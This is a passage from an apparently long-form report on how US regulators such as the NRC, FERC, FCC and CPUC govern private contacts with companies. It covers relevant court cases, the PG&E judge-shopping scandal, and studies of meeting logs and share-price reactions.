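NRC staff engineers review a company's application and write a safety evaluation. If a person or group with a sufficient interest challenges the application, a panel of administrative judges usually hears the dispute, and the commissioners who head the agency can review the panel's decision. The staff often take part in the hearing to defend their evaluation.

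In these cases, section 2.347 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Ex parte communications*, July 2026 text) bars interested outsiders from communicating privately on the merits with a "Commission adjudicatory employee", and bars those employees from inviting or entertaining such communications. The term covers the commissioners, the judges and those who advise them on the case, but not the engineers reviewing the application. FERC's ban would cover staff in a similar position if they were preparing recommendations for the decision.

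The NRC's ban starts when a hearing is noticed, or earlier for anyone who already knows the notice is coming. This is the latest start the statute allows. The ban lasts until the commissioners' time to review the decision expires.

The NRC also defines the merits more narrowly than FERC does, as the issues in dispute and any other matter that a judge seeks to refer to the commissioners or that the commissioners have approved for examination. If opponents of a reactor challenge only the earthquake analysis, section 2.347 does not ordinarily stop the company from discussing the fire protection system with a commissioner. At FERC, a dispute over one material issue extends the ban to every issue in the case.

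The NRC rule exempts requests for status reports and communications about generic safety issues unconnected with resolving a pending case. It has no separate exemption for emergencies or security. The NRC has less need of one because the ban does not cover the staff who would normally deal with an accident or a security threat.

The NRC follows the statute on penalties and on disclosing prohibited communications, and it also requires the employee to send those communications to the parties. They go into the public record of the case, whereas FERC puts them in a separate file.

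Keeping companies away from the judges would achieve little if the NRC's own engineers could pass along the companies' arguments, so section 2.348, the *Separation of Functions* rule, restricts staff as well. An employee who investigates or argues a disputed issue may not advise an adjudicatory employee on how to decide it, except as a witness or counsel. The employee may also write to the adjudicatory employee if the letter goes to all the parties, or speak to him if the parties have notice and a chance to respond.

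The commissioners also run the agency, so the rule lets them discuss budgets, priorities and the opening of investigations with the same staff. They may also ask for help with scientific principles that nobody in the case contests. But no one may use a permitted conversation as a "conduit" for a forbidden one. If a decision relies on a fact or opinion from a permitted conversation, the record must include its substance, and the parties must have a chance to dispute it.

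The NRC's separation rule goes further than the Administrative Procedure Act's, which does not apply to initial licences. It covers disputed issues in an initial licensing case and exempts only the undisputed ones. In an uncontested case, the staff who reviewed the application may advise the commissioners freely.

### Meetings with NRC staff

Most of a reactor company's dealings with the NRC are with its technical staff. Meetings with the staff come under a separate policy, which the NRC (2021) revised in *Enhancing Participation in NRC Public Meetings*. The agency has had a formal policy on such meetings since 1978. The current policy covers planned meetings about substantive regulatory issues, whether or not a case is contested, and generally allows the public to attend.

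Management Directive 3.5, *Attendance at NRC Staff-Sponsored Meetings*, which the NRC (2021) issued four months later, gives the detailed instructions. For instance, if a company wants to give engineers more technical information about a proposal under review, the meeting should be public because it could directly affect a decision. The same reasoning applies when the owner of a plant that the NRC has shut down asks to discuss restarting it.

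These are usually "observation meetings", in which the company and the staff do most of the talking and members of the public can ask the staff questions at set points in the agenda. The NRC holds two other kinds of public meeting, one to give information and answer questions and the other to gather comments on a regulatory issue.

NRC staff generally announce a public meeting at least ten days ahead and publish a summary and a list of participants afterwards. Two commenters wanted a month's notice, but the NRC thought this would make it harder to hold meetings on urgent matters.

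The policy also covers talks before an application. The NRC names "potential applicants" among the groups that staff may meet in observation meetings, so a company developing a new reactor can expect members of the public to observe when it discusses the substance of its plans. FERC's ban does not cover talks at this stage, and the agency relies on voluntary agreements instead.

NRC staff can close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information, trade secrets, personal privacy or an investigation. They can also close it if the information to be discussed is preliminary and unverified. In one of the directive's examples, a company's early calculations suggest that its cooling water system might once have been unable to cope with an accident. Confirming this will take a month of computer modelling, and NRC managers may meet the company privately in the meantime. This exception is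 sensible, since a false alarm could frighten people needlessly, but it also excludes the public when officials are first deciding how serious a problem is.

Before a closed meeting, NRC staff must normally file a notice ten days ahead that gives the reason for closure, the purpose of the meeting and the organizations attending. The notice goes into the NRC's document archive but need not appear on the public calendar, so an outsider has to search for it. If the notice contains sensitive information, the NRC withholds it.

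The policy is weaker than an ex parte rule. It does not apply to meetings with the commissioners or with offices that report directly to them. The NRC describes the policy as a matter of discretion and reserves the right to depart from it. It also contains no penalty for a company that takes part in a meeting that staff should have opened to the public.

### Drop-in meetings and site visits

Several kinds of closed meeting typically need no notice or summary. One is the drop-in meeting, which a company's senior executives request with senior NRC managers. The company may hold a licence, be applying for one or only be considering an application. Under the directive, the conversation should be a general exchange of information not directly related to any regulatory action or decision, although it may include financial or other sensitive business matters.

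A company with an application under review rarely has a purely general interest in the regulator. If an executive describes how much a project matters to investors, the manager may well connect this to the application, even if the executive never mentions it. Under the 2021 policy, staff "may" tell visitors to save a subject for a public meeting if the conversation approaches a specific decision. No one has to write a summary, so outsiders cannot check whether this happens, though an NRC watchdog examined the practice in a 2022 audit.

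Staff may also hold calls with a company to clarify written questions they have sent about its application. These calls need no notice or summary either, but staff should arrange a formal meeting if the discussion goes beyond explaining their questions. Under the directive, staff should also limit conversations over meals or in conference corridors to generic issues, public information and administrative details.

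Site visits allow much more substantial discussion. An NRC engineer may visit a company's offices to examine design calculations before writing the safety evaluation, then go to the plant to see how the company carried out the design. Under the directive, these visits are closed to the public because their timing depends on the plant's activities and on how quickly the engineer reaches any findings. The reason is practical, but a visit may contribute more to the evaluation than a public meeting does.

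### Resident inspectors

The NRC has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two to a site. These resident inspectors have offices at the plant, and they walk through it, watch tests, read maintenance records and talk to operators. NRC regulations have required companies to give them the same ready access as regular employees. The agency has also limited how long inspectors can stay at one site, to reduce the risk that familiarity will affect their judgement.

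Inspectors could not do their job if an ex parte rule required a notice before each of these conversations. The directive therefore keeps routine inspection meetings closed and requires no notice or summary, even for the exit meeting, where inspectors tell the company's managers what they have found. But after a serious event, a special inspection team normally holds its exit meeting in public. NRC managers can also open an ordinary exit meeting if public interest is high.

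The NRC publishes its resident inspectors' findings but not their conversations with plant staff. The findings have traditionally appeared in a quarterly public report, each rated by its importance to safety, although the agency withholds the details of security weaknesses. Readers can follow a plant's record over time, but they can't see what managers said at the exit meeting or whether it changed the report. This arrangement depends more on the inspectors' independence than a disclosure rule would, but it gives inspectors far better information than they could get in formal meetings.

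### The rules compared

The NRC's rule for adjudicators and its policy for staff meetings do different jobs, so the table lists them separately.

| | FERC Rule 2201 | NRC section 2.347 | NRC staff-meeting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An intervenor disputes a material issue, someone files a complaint, or FERC opens a case | A notice of hearing, or knowledge that one is coming | A planned meeting on substantive regulatory issues, even before an application |
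| Officials covered | Commissioners, judges, and staff or contractors involved in the decision | Commissioners, judges and their advisers | NRC staff, but not commissioners or offices reporting directly to them |
| Main exemptions | Emergencies, national security, other agencies, environmental analysis, affected landowners | Status reports, generic issues, undisputed issues | Secret, proprietary or preliminary information; drop-in meetings; inspections and site visits |
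| What the agency publishes | The communication or a summary, except in security cases | The communication or a summary | A notice, a summary and a list of participants; often nothing for drop-ins and routine inspections |
| When | Promptly, with a list at least every 14 days | Promptly | Notice generally ten days ahead; summary afterwards |

### Changes since the 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reform its rules and license reactors faster. The agency has since rewritten much of its hearing procedure, beginning with a November rule, *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025). That rule amended the part of the regulations that contains the ban on private contacts (section 2.347) and the separation rule (section 2.348), but it left both sections unchanged. As of July 2026, the ban still had its 2012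 wording, and the separation rule had last been amended in 2020.

The NRC next changed its mandatory hearings, which the Atomic Energy Act requires for certain licences even if nobody objects. The commissioners had traditionally used these hearings to check the staff's work at the end of a case. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since 15 May, loosened the procedure. A companion policy statement puts more emphasis on early public participation, according to *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

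The NRC turned to contested hearings last. It proposed new procedures in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, with comments due by April 2026, and announced the final rule in October. The agency aims to complete most hearings in about a year, down from the several years they often took, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule applies to hearing opportunities that open on or after its effective date, 30 days after publication.

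The new rule's change to the timing of hearings matters most for private contacts. Judges used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review, but now a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the judges accept an issue for argument. Staff engineers will therefore often be discussing an application with the company while the judges hear a dispute about it. Opponents will have less time to find out what the staff and the company told each other, and will probably depend more on the staff's meeting notices and on how quickly meeting summaries appear.

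## What court cases and scandals show

Court judgments contain some of the most detailed accounts of what people tell regulators in private, because judges can order hearings where witnesses testify about it. Most of the leading federal cases come from the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), which hears many challenges to federal agencies. A large set of company emails provides a similar account of private contacts with a state regulator in California.

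### Lobbying for a television channel

In 1956 the FCC invited written comments on whether to move Channel 2 from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis. Harry Tenenbaum, whose company had permission to use a different St. Louis channel, wanted Channel 2. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (1959), he visited the commissioners one by one in their offices, had each of them to lunch at one time or another, and gave each a turkey two years in a row.

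In February 1957, seven weeks after the deadline for comments, Tenenbaum also sent each commissioner a letter arguing that Channel 2 would reach 166,700 more homes in Illinois from St. Louis than from Springfield. His opponents' main argument was that the move would deprive Illinois of its fair share of television service. They couldn't answer his figure because they didn't know he had given it. Less than two weeks later the FCC moved the channel to St. Louis and let Tenenbaum's company use it temporarily.

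The appeals court knew nothing about this when it first upheld the decision. Tenenbaum's visits came out in 1958, when a House subcommittee took testimony about the FCC. The government's lawyers mentioned that testimony in a brief to the Supreme Court, which sent the case back. The Springfield side had lobbied too. The head of one company there had sent the FCC's chairman a telegram, and the mayor had spoken to several commissioners.

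The FCC argued that private approaches did not invalidate its decision because moving a channel was rulemaking. The Justice Department, representing the United States in the same case, disagreed, and the D.C. Circuit sided with the department. The court reasoned that fairness required an open process, whatever the proceeding was called, because the FCC was settling "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege". It added that the FCC's deadline for comments applied to private letters as well as public filings.

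The judges threw out the decision and ordered a hearing to determine who had approached the commissioners and whether any of the commissioners or companies should be disqualified.

### One record for the public and another for insiders

The next major case concerned rules for a whole industry. In 1975 the FCC restricted the films and sports that pay-television services could show, because it feared these services would outbid free television for popular programmes. Henry Geller, who had taken part in the proceeding, complained to the FCC about private lobbying. The FCC took no action, so he raised the matter in court. The judges ordered the agency to list its private contacts.

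The list ran to more than 60 pages and involved almost every party to the case, including Geller. The D.C. Circuit's *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) counts the meetings held in the five months between the end of oral argument and the adoption of the rules, when the FCC's record should have been closed. Broadcasters met FCC officials about 18 times, cable companies nine times, and film and sports interests five times each. The public-interest groups in the case had no meetings. According to Geller's brief, news of the FCC's tentative decisions leaked after each closed meeting, and lobbyists hurried to get them changed.

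The judges were concerned that they were reviewing an incomplete record. The broadcasters had privately described the sort of regulation they "could live with". If the FCC relied on that position and the broadcasters had not taken it in public, the official record was a sham. The court also pointed out that nobody had tested the companies' claims. Claims made in private may be biased or incomplete, and a company's opponents are often best able to show it.

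The D.C. Circuit could not tell whether the lobbying had changed the rules, though it thought the evidence was consistent with complaints of undue industry influence. The counts show that contact was very unequal, but not whether the public-interest groups had asked for meetings.

The court then laid down a general rule that once an agency published a proposal, its officials should refuse to discuss it privately with interested parties. If a private conversation happened anyway, the agency had to put a summary in the public file at once. Officials could generally keep earlier conversations off the file, because informal contacts are the "bread and butter" of administration.

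The court struck down the restrictions on cable television, partly because the FCC had exceeded its authority and had no evidence that the restrictions were needed. It left the amended rules for subscription broadcasting in force while a hearing examiner investigated the private contacts. The court preferred this to making the FCC start again because it could not make the commissioners forget the conversations.

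### Why the court retreated

George MacKinnon, one of the judges in the pay-television case, wrote separately that the general rule was far too broad. He wanted to confine it to proceedings in which companies compete for a valuable privilege or have a lot of money at stake against each other. Months later, in another 1977 FCC case, the other judges on his panel agreed with him.

Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, had asked the FCC to ban advertising from children's programmes and require stations to show at least 14 hours of them a week. The FCC received more than 100,000 comments, and the public strongly supported the group's aims. In 1974 officials of the National Association of Broadcasters met the FCC's chairman privately. The association then tightened its voluntary code, cutting advertising during weekend children's programmes to nine and a half minutes an hour by 1976.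 The FCC decided to see whether this worked before making any rules. The campaigners objected that the deal had been made privately and that they had no chance to comment on it.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC in *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The judges refused to apply the new rule to a proceeding that was already over, and they made clear that they disliked the rule itself. They asked why officials who had to summarize every private conversation should not also have to summarize every newspaper editorial they read, and take a lie-detector test to check that the summaries were complete. The court would have required disclosure only where parties make competing claims to a valuable privilege, as they had over Channel 2. Advertising to children was a question of general policy. An earlier FCC chairman had also met the campaigners.

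Courts can apply this line easily enough, but it doesn't fit the concern about capture very well. A whole industry can benefit from a weak rule even if no company gains an advantage over another, and here the broadcasters avoided binding rules altogether, though they had argued for self-regulation in public comments from the beginning. The D.C. Circuit thought the FCC may have been "impolitic" not to ask for comments on the industry's proposals, but did not consider this a reason to overturn the decision.

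In a 1978 case about nuclear power, the Supreme Court warned the D.C. Circuit not to make agencies follow procedures that Congress had not required. That made a court-imposed ban on private contacts even harder to defend.

### The case for open lines

The fullest argument for allowing private contacts in rulemaking came in 1981, in a dispute over air pollution. In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power stations to 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, said the agency had been about to choose a limit of 0.55 pounds. It blamed the change on an "ex parte blitz" that the coal industry mounted after the comment period closed.

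EPA had accepted almost 300 late written comments and put them all in its docket. The campaigners also objected to nine late meetings, including two that Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia held with EPA and coal industry officials. EPA had put notes of seven of the nine in the docket, though its note on one of Byrd's meetings was only 49 words long. The campaigners learned of the other two from an EPA official's calendar, which they obtained through a freedom of information request after EPA issued the rule. One was a briefing for Senate staff that EPA said it had mistakenly failed to record. The other was a White House meeting with President Carter.

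In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit found nothing unlawful in private meetings held during an informal rulemaking. The Clean Air Act did not forbid them, and Congress had chosen not to extend section 557(d)'s ban on ex parte contacts to informal rulemaking. The court also thought the meetings were valuable. It reasoned that because the officials who write general rules are unelected, their legitimacy depends partly on how open they are to the people those rules affect. It added that private contacts can bring an agency information it needs, win support for its programme and help companies prepare to comply.

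It helped EPA that the campaigners had been able to answer the industry. At the April meeting where the coal industry presented new data, they questioned its assumptions, and two weeks later they sent EPA a detailed rebuttal.

The D.C. Circuit gave a partial answer to the problem of the false record. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA may not base a rule on information outside the docket. The judges reasoned that the agency must therefore sometimes record conversations that supply information central to the rule. But EPA itself would decide which conversations were central.

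This does more to protect the evidence behind a decision than to protect the agency's choice among the options that evidence supports. An agency may have enough evidence to justify either a strict limit or a loose one. If private pressure tips it towards the loose one, the record can still fully support its decision. The judges conceded this about pressure from the president, and it seems equally true of pressure from industry.

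The court did not require EPA to record the meeting with President Carter, because the agency belongs to the executive branch and the president may supervise its policymaking. It warned that the answer might be different in an adjudication. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that section 557(d) bars the president and his staff from such contacts in a formal adjudication. Environmental groups had alleged that the White House pressed members of a high-level committee to allow logging in spotted owl habitat. A challenger must also object promptly. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Costle*, the D.C. Circuit refused to consider an environmental group's complaint about White House contacts because the group had not raised it with EPA in time. In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies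 such as the FCC and the NRC to send their significant rules to the White House for review and to consult it on their priorities. The order cannot amend a statute, so it does not lift the ban on private contacts in formal adjudications.

### When a private contact undoes a decision

Even in an adjudication, an improper contact does not automatically cancel the result. The D.C. Circuit's *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (1982), the case about Albert Shanker's dinner, calls such a decision "voidable", meaning that a court may set it aside. The judges asked whether the contact had tainted the process so badly that the decision was unfair to an innocent party or to the public interest. They considered:

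- how serious the contact was
- whether it may have influenced the decision
- whether the person who made it benefited from the decision
- whether the other side knew what had been said and could answer it
- whether a new proceeding would do any good

Tenenbaum's lobbying for Channel 2 does badly on almost all of these. He approached every commissioner, kept an important claim from his opponents and got what he wanted. Shanker had made no threats, and his side lost. The controllers' union had already made much the same arguments, so the government had a full chance to reply. The court decided that sending the case back would be "a gesture of futility".

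The dinner with Shanker may have influenced Applewhaite, the Authority member who attended, but the judge who held the special hearing thought any influence was temporary at most. Applewhaite spent more than two weeks after the dinner looking for a penalty short of stripping the union of its status, then voted to strip it.

The hearing also uncovered telephone calls from the transportation secretary, Andrew Lewis, whose department included the agency that employed the controllers. Lewis told two members of the Authority that he wanted a quick decision. Applewhaite interrupted him and told him to file a written motion. The government filed one, the union opposed it, and the Authority shortened a deadline from 25 days to 19. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the calls were improper, but said that the members should have reported them on the public record. Applewhaite still responded well,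 because he turned a private request into a public one that the union could oppose.

Applewhaite handled the dinner less well. A week later he discussed it with the Authority's solicitor, and they concluded that no crime had occurred. He told the chairman there were no problems, and nobody put the conversation with Shanker on the record. The conversation came to light because another member, Frazier, misunderstood Applewhaite's account and thought Shanker had threatened Applewhaite's career. Frazier consulted his own lawyer, who contacted the FBI. The appeals court learned of the investigation from the Justice Department the day before it was due to hear the case.

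### Judge-shopping in California

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets the prices that the state's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), may charge. In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people. By January 2014 the commission was preparing to decide what share of the cost of pipeline improvements PG&E's customers should pay. An administrative law judge would hear the case first, and PG&E cared strongly about which judge was assigned.

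The commission's rules prohibited utilities from messaging it privately about the choice of judge, as SFBay's *Judge-shopping costs PG&E $1 million* explains. Brian Cherry, PG&E's vice president for regulatory relations, still wrote privately about this to the commission's president, Michael Peevey, to Peevey's chief of staff, Carol Brown, and to another commissioner, Mike Florio. According to the Consumer Federation of California's *Shakeup at PG&E, State Agency over 'Inappropriate' Talks*, Cherry called one possible judge a "major problem for us" and complained that the company had done badly in a case before another.

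The officials discussed the case assignment with Cherry. In emails released by the CPUC (2014), Brown told him which commissioner was likely to get the case and why. Cherry replied that this would be a problem, and they went on to discuss the judge.

DanvilleSanRamon (2014) reported that Cherry's preferred judge got the case and was still in charge of it when the emails came out. The ABA Journal's *Regulator fines utility $1.05M over emails lobbying for preferred administrative judge* describes the lobbying as successful. In a statement released by the CPUC, Florio said he had taken no action on PG&E's request to replace the original judge, but admitted he should not have answered it. The emails prove that PG&E tried to influence the choice and that officials helped it by sharing inside information. It is less certain that the emails caused the change of judge.

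The breach came to light because of the explosion. San Bruno was already pressing for Peevey's removal, and litigation on the city's behalf had forced PG&E to release records. The first batch of emails, in July 2014, showed PG&E officials discussing the explosion and a possible $2 billion fine with Peevey's office. PG&E then searched 65,000 emails covering five years and, on 15 September, disclosed about 20 concerning the choice of judge.

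PG&E pointed out in its defence that it had reported these emails itself, which deserves some credit, but it did so only after outsiders had exposed other messages. Mark Toney, who ran a group representing utility customers, told KSL that the commission was letting PG&E "cherry-pick" which emails to release. At San Bruno's request, a commission judge later ordered the company to hand over its correspondence with the commission from 2010 to 2014, according to SFBay.

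PG&E fired Cherry and two other executives, and Brown lost her post as chief of staff. In November the commission voted 3–0 to fine the company $1.05 million. The Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fined $1 million for improper emails to state utility regulators* (2014) reported that Peevey and Florio did not take part. An alternative proposal would have imposed no fine.

The commission also made PG&E's shareholders, rather than its customers, bear the cost of the five-month delay caused by the investigation. Officials estimated the cost at up to $400 million, though customer groups told the Associated Press (2014) that the final figure could be much lower. For a year, PG&E could discuss cases about its prices with commissioners only at meetings open to all the parties, and it had to report certain contacts with senior staff, according to Utility Dive.

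State investigators searched the homes of Peevey and Cherry, KQED reported, while a federal grand jury looked into PG&E's ties with its regulators. In 2018 the commission approved a $97.5 million settlement with the company over other improper contacts.

In 2016, California passed Senate Bill 215, which made clear that a private conversation about which judge or commissioner will handle a case is an ex parte communication, so nobody can excuse it as a question about procedure. The law also allowed the state's attorney general to take commissioners and staff to court for breaking the rules. This second change seems sensible, because in 2014 only the company was fined, although officials had willingly taken part. But neither change makes private emails easier to find, and the old rule had failed largely because everyone who knew about the messages wanted to keep them private.

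### How the contacts came to light

None of the people involved in these cases promptly disclosed the contacts that later caused trouble. The contacts came to light through Congress, a persistent campaigner, a freedom of information request, a worried colleague and a city recovering from a disaster. Each dispute was important enough for somebody to keep investigating, and several left documents to find. If Cherry had made his requests by telephone, a search of 65,000 emails might have found nothing.

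Like the FCC's short list of violations, the known cases are a poor guide to how often officials and companies break the rules, because quiet breaches in minor proceedings are much less likely to reach a court or a newspaper. They are also no guide to how many contacts the rules prevented, since a lobbyist who decides not to call leaves no evidence. They are much better evidence of how a breach works and what a court can do about it. A judge can reopen a decision and make people disclose what they said, but usually only after someone outside the conversation has found out about it.

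## What counts of meetings and market reactions show

Researchers have used regulators' published records of private meetings to find out who meets officials and, in a few cases, to test whether companies that attend do better than companies that don't. These studies cover routine lobbying rather than scandals, so they show better than court cases how disclosure works from day to day.

### Who gets in

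In September 2002 the FCC began considering proposals to relax its limits on media ownership. Over the next eight months its officials held 71 private meetings with the largest broadcasters, according to a 2003 count by the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization. They held five with Consumers Union and Media Access Project, the two main consumer groups working on the issue. Some broadcasters sent their most senior people, including Rupert Murdoch of News Corp. On 11 March, 18 FCC officials met representatives of ABC and its owner, Disney, in six sessions. Kevin Martin, the commissioner whose vote was thought likely to settle the matter, attended 16 meetings with broadcasters.

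The FCC's spokesman replied that the public record covered all these meetings in detail. Martin said that when his schedule allowed, he would see anyone who asked, and two other commissioners had held more than a dozen informal hearings around the country. The count doesn't show how many meetings the consumer groups had asked for. It probably also misses some meetings, because the FCC did not yet require a notice of every one.

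Much more evidence comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled American financial regulation after the banking crisis. Congress left agencies hundreds of rules to write, and five agencies agreed to publish logs of their meetings with outsiders about those rules. The logs include meetings held before an agency had proposed a rule, which researchers can seldom study.

Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, used these logs to study the Volcker Rule, a part of the act that limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. She counted appearances at meetings with the five agencies about the rule between July 2010 and October 2011, when the agencies published their proposal. Financial companies, their trade associations and their law firms made 93.1% of the appearances. Everyone else, including Paul Volcker and the two senators who had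 sponsored the provision, made 31 appearances (6.9%), compared with 27 by JPMorgan Chase alone.

Krawiec calls the contacts in her tables meetings, but she counts a group meeting once for each organization present. One session between a trade association and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) listed 27 financial companies as attending. This method also inflates the count for labour and public-interest groups, since four of their five appearances at the SEC were by unions attending a single meeting. The quality of access also differed. The head of Goldman Sachs met the SEC's chairman and two of her senior staff with no other company present, while nearly all the public-interest contacts were group meetings.

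A council of regulators studying how to carry out the Volcker Rule received about 8,000 letters, but 91% were nearly identical copies of a form letter. Letters that individuals wrote themselves averaged 86 words, and Krawiec found that they gave the council no practical help in interpreting the law. Letters from trade associations averaged about 4,000 words and contained detailed legal arguments and often data.

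Krawiec also expected some financial companies to oppose others. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed strict limits on them, but they asked for a narrow rule because they wanted banks to keep investing in their funds. Large institutional investors, whom the rule was supposed to protect from conflicts of interest, hardly took part. This is a problem for any disclosure rule that relies on opponents to correct what a company says in private, because publishing a summary helps only if someone has the knowledge and staff to answer it.

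The Sunlight Foundation, a group that campaigned for open government, studied meetings on Dodd-Frank as a whole. For its *Big banks dominate Dodd-Frank meetings with regulators* (2012), Lee Drutman and a colleague searched two years of meeting logs from three agencies for the 20 banks and banking associations that had spent the most on federal lobbying. They compared these organizations' meetings with those of the national members of Americans for Financial Reform, which is a coalition of consumer groups and unions, and those of one other reform group.

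| Agency | Top 20 banks and banking associations | Reform groups |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 302 | 145 |
| Federal Reserve | 393 | 17 |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | 603 | 80 |
| Total | 1,298 | 242 |

These totals, too, count each organization separately, so a meeting with five banks counts five times. The gap was smallest at the Treasury, where reform groups came to discuss the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. On that subject they had 113 discussions with officials, against 78 for the banks. In the second year, once the bureau was running and attention had turned to more technical rules, the Treasury's figures were 116 to 21 in the banks' favor. Reform groups seem to have been able to get meetings when they had the people and the interest, and to have had much less to offer on derivatives.

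A year later, the Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks' three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) reported 2,118 meetings for financial companies and 153 for reform groups, a ratio of 14 to 1. This version appears to count each meeting once. It excludes organizations that appeared fewer than five times, which leaves out 22% of meetings and could make small campaign groups look less active than they were. It also shows that the two sides seldom attended the same meeting, so they could rarely challenge each other in front of an official.

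Each agency disclosed meetings by its own standards and on its own timetable, and the Sunlight Foundation found officials who had left meetings out until someone noticed. Elizabeth Warren, who was setting up the consumer bureau, reported her meetings so thoroughly that she may have made the Treasury look more open to reformers than it was. Timothy Geithner, the treasury secretary, was suspiciously absent from the logs.

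The foundation said in 2012 that meetings do not prove influence. But in 2013 it called the banks' strategy successful, citing delayed rules and a threshold for supervising derivatives dealers that had risen from a proposed $100 million to $8 billion. The banks wanted weaker rules, but lawsuits, pressure from Congress and staff shortages were also slowing the agencies, and a count of meetings can't show how much each of these contributed.

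The gap was narrower in California's utility cases. Strumwasser, Palmer and Larson's *Report to the California Public Utilities Commission Regarding Ex Parte Communications* (2016) counted 9,814 private contacts that parties had reported between 2001 and 2013. In a typical case, a major utility had roughly twice as many as the most active consumer group or the commission's own consumer advocate. California gave every party a right to equal time if an opponent met a commissioner, though in practice not if the opponent met a commissioner's adviser. This right may have narrowed the gap, but rate cases also nearly always have an organized opponent, and the figure compares the utility only with the most active one.

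### How to measure what a meeting is worth

To find out whether access to regulators benefits companies, a researcher needs to measure who gained from a decision. The political scientist Brian Libgober used share prices. If investors learn that a new rule is better for a company than they expected, its shares should rise within minutes. An event study compares that movement with the shares' usual movement.

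Here is an invented example. The Federal Reserve publishes a proposal at noon, when shares in Bank A cost $50.00. By 12:25 they cost $50.10. The price normally moves by about 4 cents from one minute to the next. Random ups and downs partly cancel out, so their typical size grows with the square root of the time that has passed. Over 25 minutes it is 4 cents × √25, or 20 cents. Bank A's rise of 10 cents is therefore half of a typical movement:

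10 ÷ (4 × √25) = 0.5

Libgober calls this the standardized return. The "typical movement" is a standard deviation, and dividing by it keeps a few volatile shares from dominating the average.

A rise of half a standard deviation is not unusual for one bank on one day. But across many banks and moments picked at random, the rises and falls should average out to about zero, so an average rise of half a standard deviation across dozens of announcements would be very hard to explain by chance.

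The whole market may have risen at noon for some other reason, so the researcher also needs a comparison. Suppose Bank B is a similar company that did not meet the Federal Reserve, and its shares normally move by the same amount as Bank A's. Bank B's shares rise by 5 cents, a standardized return of 0.25. Bank A's return is higher by 0.25, or 5 cents a share. If Bank A has a billion shares, the difference is worth $50 million to its shareholders.

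### Early meetings and late comments

In *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, Libgober (2020) applied this method to the Federal Reserve's Dodd-Frank rules. He collected 904 meeting logs from the agency's website and worked out which rule each one concerned, since this information was often missing. He used server records and a freedom of information request to find the exact minute at which the agency announced 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones.

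In the half hour after the Federal Reserve proposed a rule, shares in companies that had met with it beforehand rose by about half a standard deviation on average, a gain worth more than $4 billion in total. After three hours the gain was worth more than $10 billion.

Their competitors gained too, even without meeting the agency about the rule. Libgober paired each company that had met the agency with the most similar competitor that had not, matching them on size, spending on lobbying and political donations, the number of lawyers among their directors and senior managers, and the number of analysts following them. These competitors gained between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. The companies that had met the agency still gained about a quarter of a standard deviation more, a difference worth $1.5 billion to $5 billion to them. In his conclusion, Libgober values the meetings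 at $5 billion to $10 billion, but the lower range comes from the fairer comparison.

Written comments made less difference than meetings. When the Federal Reserve announced a final rule, the share prices of companies that had sent comments did almost exactly as well as those of their closest competitors that had not. They did somewhat better than those of competitors in general, but for much of the three hours Libgober studied, that difference could have been due to chance.

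He explains the contrast by who makes the choices inside an agency, and when. Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve to ensure that banks' fees on debit-card purchases were reasonable. A staff team surveyed banks about their costs and settled on a price cap of 12 cents per transaction. When the proposal reached the governors who head the agency, one of them asked why it put them "in the price-setting business". About 11,000 comments, hearings in Congress and a nearly successful repeal bill followed. The Federal Reserve raised the cap to about 21 cents but did not abandon it. The official who led the team and two of her colleagues had attended more than half of the early meetings with outsiders, while Ben Bernanke, the chairman, had attended one.

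If Libgober is right, many ex parte rules start too late. The FCC's disclosure duty, like the one ACUS recommends, starts only when the agency publishes a proposal, so it misses the earlier meetings, which were associated with the largest gains in Libgober's data. A rule that covered only the heads of the agency would also have missed most of the debit-card meetings. The Federal Reserve's logs covered both the early stage and the staff, which made the study possible.

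### Did the meetings cause the gains?

The companies that asked for meetings were not a random selection. A company may seek a meeting because it already knows that a rule could help it, in which case its shares might have risen even without the meeting. Matching each company with a similar competitor reduces this problem only to the extent that the two are alike. Some pairs were close, such as Zions and Fifth Third, two regional American banks, but Santander of Spain and Westpac of Australia were a poorer match.

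Libgober ran two checks that make chance an unlikely explanation. When he replaced the real announcement times with random ones, the gains disappeared. He also looked at how companies that lobbied on some rules fared on rules they had not lobbied on, and found that their shares did about as well as those of their passive competitors. This second check suggests that the companies were not simply better at coping with regulation in general, but it doesn't rule out that they chose to lobby on the rules where they had most to gain.

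He also tested whether share prices responded to what the rules said. He read 215 comment letters from listed companies and noted the first three requests in each. About three-quarters of the letters won at least a partial concession, but only 5% won all three requests in full. An hour after the final rule, shares in the companies that had won something had outperformed shares in those that had won nothing, so investors seem to have been reacting to the content of the rules.

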